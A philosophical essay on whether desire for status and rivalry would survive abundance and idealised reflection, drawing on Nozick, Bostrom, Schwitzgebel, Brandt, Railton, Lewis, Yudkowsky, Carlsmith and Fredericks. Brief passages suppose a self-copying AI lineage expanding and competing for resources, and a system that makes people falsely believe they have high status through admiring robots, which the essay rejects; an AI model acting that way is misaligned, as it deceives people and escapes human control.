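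Real rankings aren't independent. Someone who wins at chess is probably better than average at bridge too, so fewer people win anything. But people can choose their contests. If Ben gives up bronze for marble, he and Ana can each be the best in town at what they do. If everyone spread out like this, 100 contests would be enough for 100 winners, but each winner would be the only entrant.

Adding rankings also gives people more chances to rank low. Ana's average rank across 100 independent rankings of 100 people will probably be close to 50.5, and she will probably come near the bottom in a few. More rankings help her only if she judges herself mainly by the ones in which she does well.

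In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that there is no standard for doing something well apart from how well others do it or could do it. He gives the example of a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional player, arrives. People take no pride in abilities that everyone has, such as speaking a language. So Nozick expects that if a society makes people equal in one respect, they will compare themselves in whatever respects still set them apart.

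The hope that equal wealth would end comparison faces a serious problem, because people can compare things other than wealth. Sculptors who all have good workshops can still compare their talent, and if they are equally talented they can compare their charm. Having many contests, so that more people can come first in something, may not solve this, because people can rank the contests too. Winning does little for a person's status if everyone thinks the contest is silly. The town's best sculptor and its best thimble collector have both come first, but they may both know which of them other people admire.

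Nozick says the best way for a society to avoid wide differences in self-esteem is for its members not to agree on which dimensions of comparison matter most. Each person then has a better chance of finding something they do fairly well and that some other people think important. He has doubts about making people equal, but he and Rawls are closer on this question than their reputations suggest.

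Chess gives some evidence that people can ignore a superior competitor. The Economist reports that interest in the game has grown since 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Players know that a machine could beat them and still care how they rank among humans. A superior human may be harder to ignore.

None of this helps if Ana specifically wants to be a better sculptor than Ben. She could become the town's best potter and best swimmer without getting any closer to that.

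### Adding people at the bottom

Bostrom also considers whether people could gain status by adding new beings who rank below them. Suppose 100 newcomers join a group of 100 people and take the bottom 100 places. The share of other members that an original member outranks rises from half to about 75% on average. With 900 newcomers, it rises to about 95%.

Adding newcomers below the original members might please someone who wants to be in the top tenth, but it doesn't move anyone up a place. If Ana was second to Ben, she is still second, and Bostrom's two billionaires would still be competing over their yachts. The newcomers also take the low positions that the original members were glad to escape. With 100 newcomers, they outrank about 25% of the others on average, and the average across the whole group is still 50%.

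One could try to create newcomers who don't mind being at the bottom. Then some people would gain and nobody would feel a loss. (Whether it is wrong to want someone to look down on is a separate question.) But outranking such beings may not be worth much. Ana already makes better sculptures than any five-year-old, and she takes no satisfaction in it. Outranking the newcomers would satisfy her only if they cared about sculpture and were fairly good at it, and then some of them would probably overtake some of the original members. The newcomers might be more useful as an audience, since Ana could enjoy the admiration of people who understood her work, whether or not she outranked them.

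### Whether people want status for itself

Several studies suggest that some people want status for more than the money and other goods it brings them.

In *Is More Always Better?*, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) surveyed 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked respondents to choose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead of others. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in vacation time.

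These were hypothetical choices by people at one university. Some respondents may also have reasonably doubted that prices would stay the same. In a town where everyone else earns twice as much as you, other buyers will outbid you for the house by the sea, even if you don't care what they think of you. So a preference for relative income could come from wanting goods in fixed supply rather than status.

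Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler tried to rule out material motives in *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004). In their experiment, run in several countries, players could give up some expected earnings for a better chance of being publicly recognised as the winner of a first round. The recognition had no effect on what they could earn afterwards. Many players made the trade, although the strength of the effect varied between countries. This is better evidence that people want status as an end, at least in the sense that they will pay for it when it brings them nothing else. But the stakes were small and the game was short, and people who have found admiration useful all their lives may enjoy it from habit, much as Mill's misers enjoy money.

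Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland (2015) reviewed a wide body of research in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* and concluded that it is. They found that people's wellbeing, self-esteem and health appear to depend on the status that others give them. People keep track of their status, prefer groups in which it is higher, and react strongly to threats to it. This pattern holds across cultures, ages and personalities, and the desire for status doesn't seem to be just a need to belong.

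In the review, status means respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others. A town could come to respect both Ana and Ben more, but they can't both move up in a ranking of two. The review therefore strongly supports the claim that people would still want respect in a world of plenty, but gives rather less support to the claim that they would still want to outrank each other. However, the finding that people prefer groups in which they have higher status suggests that the two desires are hard to separate in practice.

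People's beliefs about status also affect how they pursue it. *Is Status a Zero-Sum Game?* (Andrews-Fearon and Davidai, 2022) reports ten studies with 3,372 participants in total. Believing that one person can rise in a hierarchy only if another falls made participants more inclined to seek rank through dominance, which relies on fear and intimidation, but not through prestige, which relies on respect and admiration. If a world with many separate contests weakened that belief, people there might treat their rivals better even if they wanted status as much as ever. Nobody has tested this, but it seems to me a more realistic hope than the desire for status disappearing.

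Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found that people more readily believe that others gain at their expense than that they gain at the expense of others. The pattern appeared in international relations, negotiations, party politics and workplace hierarchies. Ana may feel that she lost something when Ben won a prize but that he lost nothing when she won hers, so we should be careful about using her sense of injury to judge how much rivalry there is.

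The participants in all these studies grew up in societies where status helps people get jobs, money and partners, a limitation that better experiments of the same kind couldn't remove. Even when researchers take the material reward out of a game, players' past experience of such rewards may still affect how they play. Very rich people are perhaps the closest test case, but they too live in a world where most goods are scarce for most people. The studies also measure what people want or how they behave now, whereas premise (3) is about what people would want after idealisation. Even a universal desire could be one that most people would prefer not to have.

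### Reproduction and the return of scarcity

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that abundance probably wouldn't last. He is responding to Bostrom's idea of a "plastic" world, in which technology gives people almost complete control over their surroundings.

Evolution by selection requires only that some beings reproduce faster than others and that the traits causing this are heritable. Schwitzgebel thinks most technological utopias would meet both conditions. For example, an advanced AI system that could copy itself and keep its descendants' design stable would start a lineage. If the lineage reproduced faster than it died out, it would grow exponentially, and once there were several lineages, they would compete. People with no interest in reproducing would still have to compete with this growing population for resources.

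Expanding into space would only delay the problem. Schwitzgebel imagines descendants who can use 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light, and points out that this is still a finite amount. A sphere that expands at a constant speed grows eightfold in volume between years 1,000 and 2,000, while a population that doubles every century becomes 1,024 times as large. Those who stay near the crowded centre would notice the shortage first.

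Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that reproductive competition would be hostile, since selection often favours cooperation and might even favour benevolence or good taste. He allows that some futures would have none, but guesses that they would be unstable, because a single exponentially growing lineage would be enough to restart the competition.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody could stop that lineage or confine it to its own resources. Suppose everyone had a secure share, and parents had to provide for their offspring out of their own. A fast-growing lineage would then make itself poor without taking anything from Ana. On this view, people might need property to keep their plenty, whereas Hume thought property would be useless in a world of plenty. The rule would have to bind every lineage, including those at the edge of an expanding civilisation, and someone would have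 to enforce it for a very long time. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom describes a world coordinated at the highest level as one possible outcome of the transition to advanced AI, so the power to enforce the rule might exist, though it would carry obvious dangers.

If Schwitzgebel is right, the dissolution argument may still be valid, but the future it describes won't last. His argument also partly answers the charge of impoverishment, because people who had to compete for resources would have plenty of difficult and important things to do. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes reflection would end rivalry for good. Ana and Ben might think carefully and stop wanting to outdo each other, while other lineages kept the desire to expand and left more descendants. After enough generations, most of Ana's and Ben's neighbours would come from those lineages.

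## What idealising a person does to a desire

According to premise (2), Ana has most reason to care about what she would care about after idealisation. Whether that includes outranking Ben depends on what idealisation does to her, and philosophers who use the idea disagree about that. Some would only give her more information. Others would also let her drop desires she dislikes having, or give her many more years in other people's company.

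We need a few more facts about Ana to compare these proposals. She was the middle one of three sisters, and her parents paid attention to whichever daughter had just won something. Ana rarely won. She makes better sculpture when Ben is ahead of her. She is ashamed of how much she wants to outrank him and would be glad to stop wanting it. Ben wants to outrank her about as much, but he isn't ashamed at all.

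### Four tests for one desire

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient draws on the science of her day, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. She repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every item of this information that could affect the desire. Brandt describes the reflection as "value-free" because nobody tells her what is worth wanting.

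Brandt thinks some desires are unlikely to survive idealisation because of how people acquired them. Sometimes a person generalises from an untypical case, as when a man bitten once by a dog comes to fear all dogs. Severe deprivation early in life can also leave a person with an exaggerated desire for whatever was missing. Childhood poverty may produce a drive to pile up wealth, and childhood neglect may produce a drive for recognition.

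This comes close to premise (3), because it connects a shortage with a desire that clear thinking would correct. Ana's wish to outrank Ben seems a good candidate for such a desire. Suppose she spends many evenings picturing the relevant facts, including that her parents stopped comparing their daughters decades ago and that her pleasure at winning last year's prize lasted about a week. The wish weakens for some months and then stops weakening. By Brandt's test, what remains of it is rational, even though it began with a shortage of attention.

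*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on this theory, questions whether people would lose such desires by reflecting on where they came from. It also argues that the therapy separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. That seems right in Ana's case, because her wish might have disappeared if she were more suggestible, and it is hard to see why her suggestibility should affect whether the wish was rational.

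We also can't tell from a desire's history whether it is still a desire for a means. Mill's misers were one example. The philosopher Donald Hubin adds the example of a woman who associates turning on taps with cool drinks so strongly that she comes to want to do it for its own sake.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton idealises an adviser to Ana and leaves Ana as she is. The adviser is a version of Ana who has full and vivid knowledge of Ana and her circumstances, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning. What is good for Ana is what this adviser would want her to want in her actual situation, which can differ from what the adviser wants for herself. An adviser who knows every street in town has no use for a map, but she would want Ana to carry one. Similarly, she may feel nothing about Ben and still want Ana to go on wanting to beat him, because she knows Ana sculpts much better when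 she does. She might even want Ana to want it for its own sake, if a rivalry kept up only as a tactic would never get Ana to the workshop by six.

So Ana's wish to win passes Railton's test at full strength, although the adviser sees nothing valuable in winning. This supports the heroic view less than it seems to, because the adviser would change her mind if she found another way to get Ana to do the same work.

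*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing a thing to mean wanting to want it, and ideal conditions to mean the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Ana must therefore imagine, in as much detail as she can, being the better sculptor, including the announcement, Ben's face and the following morning. She finds that she still wants it and still wishes she didn't. By Lewis's test, outranking Ben is not a value for her, even though she still desires it after picturing it accurately.

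In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI system serving humanity should act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where those wishes agreed strongly enough.

Yudkowsky illustrates becoming more like the person one wishes to be with the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If Fred hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Ana's case is much milder, but she too hopes to grow out of a desire.

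Growing up farther together might change Ana even more. People influence one another, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them nicer, rather than work out who Ana would become if she made all her decisions "alone in a padded cell". So the Ana whose wishes count has spent many more years among other people, including Ben. If she and Ben both still want to win after that, their wishes conflict, and neither wish would have much influence. But both might also want there to be a prize to compete for, and if enough other people agreed, the AI system could keep the contest going without favouring either of them.

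Premise (2) needs a single account of what Ana has most reason to care about, so these tests compete here even though they have different purposes. Brandt is judging a desire, Railton is describing what is good for a person, and Yudkowsky is looking for something to do on behalf of everyone at once. Part of Ana's wish survives Brandt's test, all of it survives Railton's, and none of it survives Lewis's. Lewis's test would also give the opposite result if Ana were proud of her rivalry, as Ben is of his, even if scarcity stayed the same.

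### Changing Ana and changing the town

*Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation in defence of idealisation, defines it as representing "the world and the agents within it" as more perfect than they are. This definition covers improving both the person who values something and the circumstances in which she values it. Premise (3) tends to merge the two, because it states that idealisation removes concerns that exist only because goods are scarce.

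Suppose we idealise Ana as much as we like but leave her in a town with one workshop. She would probably still want Ben's application to fail. She might refuse to cheat and might feel sorry for him, but she would see clearly that his success would shut her out. Her wish for him to fail exists only because workshops are scarce, and idealising her hasn't removed it.

To see how the two operations combine, consider three of Ana's concerns:

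- She hopes that Ben's application for the workshop will fail this year.
- She resents Ben because she believes, wrongly, that he copied one of her bronzes.
- As a precaution, she tries to keep Ben out of favour with the town clerk, in case workshops are short in later years.

The table shows which of these would lapse, assuming that when there are enough workshops the supply really is secure.

| | Ana has not reflected | Ana has reflected |
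|---|---|---|
| **One workshop** | None | The resentment |
| **A workshop for everyone** | The hope about his application | The hope, the resentment and the precaution |

Ana gives up the precaution only when workshops become plentiful and she reflects on whether the shortage could return. While there is only one workshop, the precaution is sensible, if unattractive, and reflection gives her no reason to think it imprudent. Once there are plenty, it has no point, but without that reflection she may keep it up for years.

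Ana's wish to be the better sculptor isn't in the table because neither operation is guaranteed to remove it. She could have her own workshop, know all the facts and still want to win. So if her rivalry over the lease ends when the town builds a second workshop, that isn't evidence that reflection would end the rest of her rivalry.

Railton's test separates improving a person from changing her circumstances, since it improves the adviser and leaves Ana where she is. We would have to consult the adviser again after the town had changed, because she might recommend rivalry while Ana needs prize money for the rent and advise against it once she doesn't. Yudkowsky's condition about growing up together combines the two, because the company a person keeps is part of her circumstances. If twenty years of conversation with Ben made Ana kinder, it would be hard to tell how much of the change came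 from insight and how much from living near Ben.

The difference matters for premise (5), which uses idealised concerns to judge whether a future is poorer. An idealised Ana in the town with one workshop might look ahead to a world of plenty and dread the end of the contest. An idealised Ana who had lived in that world for decades might not miss the contest. Even if each knew everything about the other, they might still disagree. A critic of the dissolution argument will suspect that the later Ana has just got used to doing without, like Elster's fox. But a defender can reply that the shortage shaped the earlier Ana just as much.

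### Whether desires need improving

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks what could justify any of these improvements. People have good reason to change a weak battery in a watch, because there is a correct time and the watch may otherwise show the wrong one. But if a watch's reading determined what time it was, whatever it showed would be correct, and nobody would have reason to change the battery.

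Enoch thinks the same applies to theories on which a thing is good for Ana because she wants it. If her wanting it makes it good, her current desires should be enough. Idealising her first seems to make sense only if there is an independent truth about what is good for her, and on these theories there is none. He grants that idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones, but he considers it ad hoc to adopt a procedure just because one likes its answers.

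Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that idealising is meant to ensure that a person desires the thing as it really is, not as she falsely imagines it. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They can do this with no favourite answer in mind. They are trying to get an independent fact right, but that fact is about what each flavour tastes like to her, not which one she ought to prefer.

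Enoch also thinks that such theories lose their appeal when they move away from people's actual desires, since they are attractive because they require a person's good to engage her and not seem alien to her. Sobel is unconvinced, because it would be strange for someone to refuse to ask the locals about restaurants on the grounds that she does not yet have the desires she would form after hearing their answers.

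*Normative Reasons*, another reply to Enoch, argues that ordinary talk about reasons presupposes only that people can misrepresent them, so it doesn't favour objective values over values that depend on people's responses. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He begins by observing that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of those responses.

Someone who believes in independent truths about value can accept both the comparison with the watch and premise (2). But then we need to know whether rivalry has value before we can predict whether she would lose interest in Ben, and that is much of what the dissolution argument was supposed to help us decide.

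Someone who rejects independent truths can use Sobel's reply, which I find persuasive as far as it goes. It gives a good reason to make sure Ana knows what winning is like, but no reason to make her calmer or kinder, or to remove desires she is ashamed of. Ana has won before, so she already has a fairly accurate idea of what it is like, and she still wants it. Premise (2) is easiest to defend if idealisation only informs people, but premise (3) is then harder to defend.

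### Lives that need different characters

Sobel had raised a different problem in a 1994 article, and Connie Rosati raised it in another in 1995. Both were criticising the theory that a person's good is what she would want with full information. They couldn't see how anyone could get an accurate impression of every life open to her. Sobel's example is someone who tries to find out what each of her possible first kisses would be like. After the first few, she could no longer experience the next one as a person who had never kissed anybody.

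Whole lives can be even harder to compare, because they may require different characters. Ana can know what it is like to compete with Ben for forty years only if she cares about winning, and what it is like to sculpt for forty years without wondering who is better only if she doesn't. If she lived one life after the other, the first would affect how she experienced the second. We could imagine wiping her memory in between and giving her both sets of memories at the end, but her character at that point would still affect how she compared them. A competitive Ana might well find the second life dull, while an uncompetitive Ana might well find the first exhausting.

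One reply is that Ana doesn't need to compare every possible life. Sobel notes that Lewis requires accurate imagination, but not knowledge of every truth. People also seem able to judge some alternatives quite well without living through them. Ana can probably predict how she would feel about having her own workshop, because she would be much the same person in it.

The reply works less well for a lifetime without rivalry, which would change what she was like as well as what she had. Unfortunately for the dissolution argument, that is the comparison it needs. Premise (2) may still be true, but we would have little idea what followed from it in this case. (Sobel doesn't claim to have answered every objection of this kind, though he still thinks theories based on informed desires are the most plausible accounts of wellbeing available.)

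### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith's doubts are more general. He imagines a robot whose goal, maximising paperclips, is written in one place in its program. An engineer could give the robot more information and intelligence, then check that the goal was still the same. People have no such place. Idealisation has to make a jumble of desires, beliefs and habits coherent, so it is hard to tell whether a procedure has clarified Ana's values or replaced them.

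One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might regard this change as brainwashing before she read the novel, but afterwards she would believe she had learned something important. A novel that reliably made people lose their ambition would raise the same difficulty about whether Ana's idealisation should include reading it.

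Giving Ana every fact would not settle how to idealise her desire to win. No human mind could hold them all. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that could, with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to build a world of tiny mirrored machines that compute something it can't explain to him, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He doesn't know whether to believe it. Even a mind like that would have conflicting desires, and the facts wouldn't determine how to resolve them. If Ana wants to win when she is excited but not when she is calm, no fact about the world makes the calm hour the right time to ask her.

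Ana might instead choose the procedure by her present attitudes. But these conflict too, because she wants to beat Ben and also wants not to want it. Carlsmith points out that both are only desires, and that it isn't obvious why the desire about a desire should win. This is a particular problem for Lewis's test, in which the desire about a desire always wins. Ana could also choose badly, by picking a procedure that stopped her from ever learning something she would have wanted to know.

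We could use the procedure that Ana would choose if she were idealised, but this is circular, since we still don't know how to idealise her. Requiring her to approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help much, because effective brainwashing would also leave her approving of what was done to her.

If nothing singles out one procedure, there may be many idealised Anas who want different things. What she ends up wanting could depend on the order in which she learned the facts. An Ana who read the Stoics before she met Ben might end up indifferent to him, while one who read them ten years into the rivalry might not. Carlsmith doesn't think we can count on all reasonable procedures leading a person to want much the same things.

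He also suggests that some disagreement might be tolerable. He doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, whatever else they disagreed about. Similarly, nearly all the idealised Anas would presumably refuse to smash Ben's moulds, even if they were split on whether to keep trying to beat him. Premise (2) would then yield a firm answer about sabotage but none about the wish to win. In an exchange with Wei Dai, Carlsmith guessed that his own idealised self would care less about his place in the world, but Ana's might not.

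A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed idealising people in small steps, so that each version of a person could approve the next. Carlsmith thought this was reasonable. It would at least prevent Ana from turning into a stranger overnight. But the reader thought the method would quickly lose its value after fixing the most obvious problems, and that people would then face hard questions about which further steps were best.

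Carlsmith's last worry is that idealisation makes people too passive. Suppose that Ana should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has full information. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do, which is what she is trying to decide. At some point she has to choose without consulting a better version of herself. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by making such choices, and that they can do so now, without waiting until they are ideal. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that "your counterfactual self does not bind you", so his friend would be free to reject that self.

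On this view, Ana might learn that an idealised version of her would lose interest in Ben and decide to keep the rivalry anyway, or she might give it up even though her idealised self would have kept it. The decision would be hers, but it may not be enough, since she has wanted to stop minding for years and Carlsmith accepts that some changes of this kind are hard and others impossible. Premise (2) would then be too strong as it stands. Knowing what she would care about after idealisation would be useful to Ana, especially for recognising mistakes like her resentment over the bronze, but it wouldn't by itself settle what she has most reason to care about.

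How much she should listen to the advice may depend on how sure she already is. Another reader of the essay pointed out that people with few settled convictions can mostly expect to gain by deferring to reflection, but people with firm ones might give up something they think is worth fighting for. Ana, who is ashamed of her rivalry, may have less to lose than Ben, who enjoys his.

Yudkowsky is willing to let a machine extrapolate people's desires a long way, but he doesn't want people to do the same to their friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. So Ana shouldn't overrule Ben on the ground that he would stop wanting to win if he thought about it properly.

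Yudkowsky would also give our distant idealised selves more power to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, if they valued sculpture prizes, that might be a good reason to protect existing prizes but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them.

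## Reasons to think reflection would end rivalry

Ana may not have to obey her idealised self, but she could still be curious about what that self would want. Premise (3) is that idealisation would remove concerns that exist only because goods are scarce. Writers who think reflection would weaken rivalry have suggested several ways this might happen. Ana might learn where her wish to beat Ben came from and stop trusting it. She might notice that Ben has the same wish and that they can't both get what they want. She might decide the wish is selfish, or she might come to see herself as one person among billions and stop minding where she ranks.

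Only the thought about where the wish came from has much to do with scarcity. The others would apply just as well to rivalry that scarcity had not caused. If any of those others is sound, it supports step (4), that rivalry would not survive idealisation, without relying on (3).

### Learning where a desire came from

Suppose Ana accepts that people evolved to want rank because high rank once meant eating first. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), sets out how a story like this could count against a value. The argument has two premises:

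- Evolution explains why a person holds a certain belief about what is valuable.
- Evolution is an "off-track" process, which means that it doesn't tend to produce such beliefs because they are true.

Suppose Ana believes that being the better sculptor is worth wanting for its own sake. If her ancestors' hunger would have led her to believe this whether or not it was true, then her confidence is no evidence that it is true and, on this argument, her belief is unjustified.

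The argument applies only to beliefs. A taste for sugar isn't true or false, so learning its history gives people no belief to withdraw. Kahane also points out that arguments of this kind presuppose that facts about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If winning is valuable for Ana only because she would still want it after reflection, there is no independent fact about its value that evolution could have misled her about.

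Sharon Street starts from much the same history in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) but uses it to argue against independent truths about value. She argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Someone who believes in independent truths about value could say that selection had nothing to do with them, but then it would take remarkable luck for people's values to be anywhere near those truths. Or they could say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truths, but Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler explanation that certain values led people to behave in ways that left more offspring. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that killing another male's young was right.

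Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of valuers. On that view, Ana can accept the evolutionary story and still value victory, as long as doing so fits with her other values. This is a problem for the dissolution argument because idealising subjectivism, the view closest to premise (2), also bases value on people's attitudes, and on views of this sort a value's origin in scarcity does the least to undermine it.

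A more familiar objection is that the argument would remove too much. Human children are helpless for years, and when food and safety were scarce, parents who loved their children probably had more who survived. If Ana should disown her wish to beat Ben because of where it came from, she should apparently disown her love for her daughter too. Kahane thinks that if these arguments work, they lead to a radical revision of people's values, so philosophers can't use them to reject only the values they already dislike. A defender might reply that love, unlike much rivalry, benefits the person it is directed at. That may well be true, but it is a reason to prefer love to rivalry whatever their origins.

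A narrower version of the argument is stronger. In an online discussion of status, one participant suggests that allies and rank mattered much more in small tribal societies than they do now, so people tend to overestimate their importance. This implies that Ana's dread of losing suits a world in which losing was dangerous, not that rank is worthless. Someone whose band of fifty turned against them might have starved, whereas Ana will still eat if she loses the prize. Reflection could show her that losing would not be the disaster she fears.

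The same reasoning is less convincing when applied to the wish for status itself. Another participant asks why mathematics professors work so hard for the respect of the few people who understand them, when they could do better by impressing a wider public if status is "about gaining allies and mates". But the participant confuses why a desire evolved with what a person wants. A professor who wants the respect of the best mathematicians isn't trying and failing to attract mates.

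Whether reflection would weaken the desire for status may depend on why people have it. In the discussion of *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a forum post, one contributor describes Jacob Cannell's view that people have no basic drive for status and seek it as a proxy for influence over the future. Another contributor disagrees, and thinks genes build in a specific drive for status that is stronger in some people than in others. If Cannell is right, Ana might lose interest on learning that being the town's best sculptor gives her no influence over anything. If the drive is innate, she may still want to be the best after learning why she wants it, just as most people still like cake after learning why they like it.

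People who think hard about status don't all react alike. In one exchange, one person promises another that social occasions become more exciting once you notice the contest for position. The other replies that understanding it had made such occasions even duller, because they had at least been a mystery before. Two anecdotes can't show how common either reaction is, but they count against the idea that insight has only one possible effect.

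### When not everyone can win

In a post about designing a benevolent AI system, Phil Goetz imagines two systems that each try to give people what they value. One serves people whose values don't involve comparison, which is difficult. The other serves people who want others to consider them better than everybody else, which Goetz says is impossible. No arrangement can move everyone up the ranking.

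Readers made several replies:

- Even if most people are doomed to go on losing contests for status, there may be worlds in which the losers would much rather lose. Ben might prefer second place in a town full of superb sculpture to first place in a dull one.
- People rarely insist on the best imaginable outcome. They look for the best partner they think they can get, for example, so they may settle for a respectable rank.
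- A clever enough system could make everyone *believe* that they had high status, perhaps by surrounding them with admiring robots. Goetz rejects this, because it gives people a feeling in place of the thing they value. Ana wants to be better than Ben, and believing it falsely wouldn't make her so.
- People could persuade one another to enjoy activities from which everyone gains. The reader who proposed this would distrust a machine that went around converting people, but was happy to do it in person.

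The first two replies show that Goetz's system could still do a lot of good. The last comes closest to the dissolution argument, because Ana and Ben would stop wanting incompatible things. But it mostly explains why Ana's changing her mind would be convenient for other people, when she needs to know whether she has a reason to change it.

Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and the long-term future, suggested that wanting high status in a small group might be "crazy" in the same way as scope insensitivity, the failure to care in proportion to the numbers affected. For example, someone might pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Most people who notice this in themselves are embarrassed by it. Wei Dai used scope insensitivity to argue that people shouldn't keep every value evolution gave them, but he thought it was unclear which ones they should give up.

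The comparison seems weaker than it first looks. Someone who gives the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 usually thinks that each bird matters, so by their own standards the larger number should matter more. Ana has no such standard, because she wants to beat Ben and doesn't think that outranking a million people would be a million times as good as outranking one. A reader made a similar point, replying that wanting status isn't logically inconsistent.

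Another participant in the thread proposed a simpler test. They said that much of social life is zero-sum (one person's gain is another's loss) or even negative-sum (people lose more than they gain overall). For the purposes of Yudkowsky's extrapolation, they considered such elements bad in the way that scope insensitivity is bad. Wei Dai answered that he had been asking what individuals should value now, and he wasn't sure that being zero-sum had much to do with that.

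He was right to resist, because a conflict between two people isn't automatically a mistake by either of them. Suppose Ana and Ben fall in love with the same man. They can't both marry him, but it would be odd to conclude that either of them had made a mistake in loving him. If Ana wanted to spend the whole of Saturday at the workshop and the whole of Saturday at the sea, she would have to give up at least one plan, since both are hers. Rivalry is different because no one person has both Ana's wish to beat Ben and Ben's wish to beat Ana.

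If Ana cares about Ben, her own desires can conflict. His disappointment then spoils her victory a little, and on reflection she might care less about winning, or hope that he wins next year. A mother who plays draughts with her small son often stops wanting to win at all. But this depends on how much Ana cares about Ben, and learning more might not make her care more about him. If Ana and Ben each believed that they *deserved* first place, at least one of them would be mistaken, but that person might give up the belief and still want to win.

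Yudkowsky's proposal gives incompatible wishes little influence, but those wishes would not necessarily vanish. If a town votes 500 to 500 on a new bridge, nobody builds the bridge, but all thousand voters may still think what they thought before. One participant in the thread said that deciding which drives to keep means working out everything a person prefers, and that no simpler rule will do. If that is right, the rule "drop whatever is zero-sum" would not work.

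### Whether wanting to win is ungenerous

Wanting to win might be bad even if it isn't irrational. Fredericks (2018), in *When Wanting the Best Is Bad*, calls a desire exclusionary if satisfying it would make it logically impossible for anyone else to have the desired thing. Examples are wanting the highest marks in the class, the Olympic gold medal, or to be the first of one's friends to have a grandchild. Wanting full marks, a personal best or a grandchild is not exclusionary, since other people can have these too. Whether a desire is exclusionary depends largely on how the person thinks of what they want. For example, one student may want to do well in a test to confirm that she understands the course, and another to outperform his classmates.

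Fredericks argues that people have moral reasons to reduce exclusionary desires if they can do so without giving up something at least as important. She assumes that desires reflect judgements about what is valuable, so people can revise them by reasoning, though seldom by a simple act of will. For example, as a graduate student she wanted to finish her doctorate faster than her peers, and she kept wanting this even though she thought it was stupid.

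Her argument is relevant to idealisation because someone who thought clearly and found the argument sound might lose the desires it criticises. This assumes the person also wants to be good, which clear thinking doesn't guarantee.

Part of the case is that exclusionary desires do harm by leading people to compete. Fredericks cites research that connects competition with cheating among students, corruption in business, anxiety and damaged relationships. In one experiment on saving, participants saved too little and earned less over a simulated lifetime when they knew how they ranked against others. But much of this harm depends on scarcity. Students have less reason to cheat if nothing depends on their marks, and people with everything they want don't need savings. The anxiety and damaged relationships might persist without scarcity. Fredericks also says she knows of no study of exclusionary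 desires as such, so this evidence is indirect even for today's world.

The other part of the case is that generous people want others to have good things, no matter who provides them. If Ana wants something that only one person can have, she can get it only if everyone else goes without it. Fredericks therefore considers her exclusionary desire functionally equivalent to a desire that everyone else go without. On this view, a chess player's desire to win is functionally equivalent to a desire that her opponent lose. Generous people would also prefer a community with fewer exclusionary desires, because more of its members' desires could then be satisfied.

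Ten friends might race along a river every Sunday. Each wants to win and wants the other nine to want it too, because otherwise they would just be out for a run. Nine of them lose every week, but all ten come back. One of the good things they want is opponents who are trying to beat them, so a runner who eased off near the finish to give someone else a turn would annoy the people she was trying to be generous to.

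Fredericks would keep sport. She thinks athletes can run for fun, for a personal best or to meet a fixed standard, and she accepts that sport would then be somewhat different. The ten friends could all race against the clock, but each of them could do that alone on another day, and they seem to come on Sundays for something else.

She might answer that each runner wants to win only as a means to a good race. In her example, a candidate for president wants to win only because that would be best for everyone, and she suggests that this isn't really an exclusionary desire. Some runners may be like the candidate. But others want to win for the sake of winning and are glad that everyone else wants to win too, and they don't seem to be treating anyone badly.

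The claim that the two desires are equivalent also goes too far. If Ana wins the race, nobody else does. Nobody else wins if the friends cancel it because of rain either, but then Ana hasn't got what she wanted. Someone who only wanted the others not to win would be happy with the cancellation. So we can tell the two desires apart by asking how a person would feel if there were no contest, or if her main rival sprained an ankle the night before. Someone who would feel relieved about the ankle can fairly be called ungenerous.

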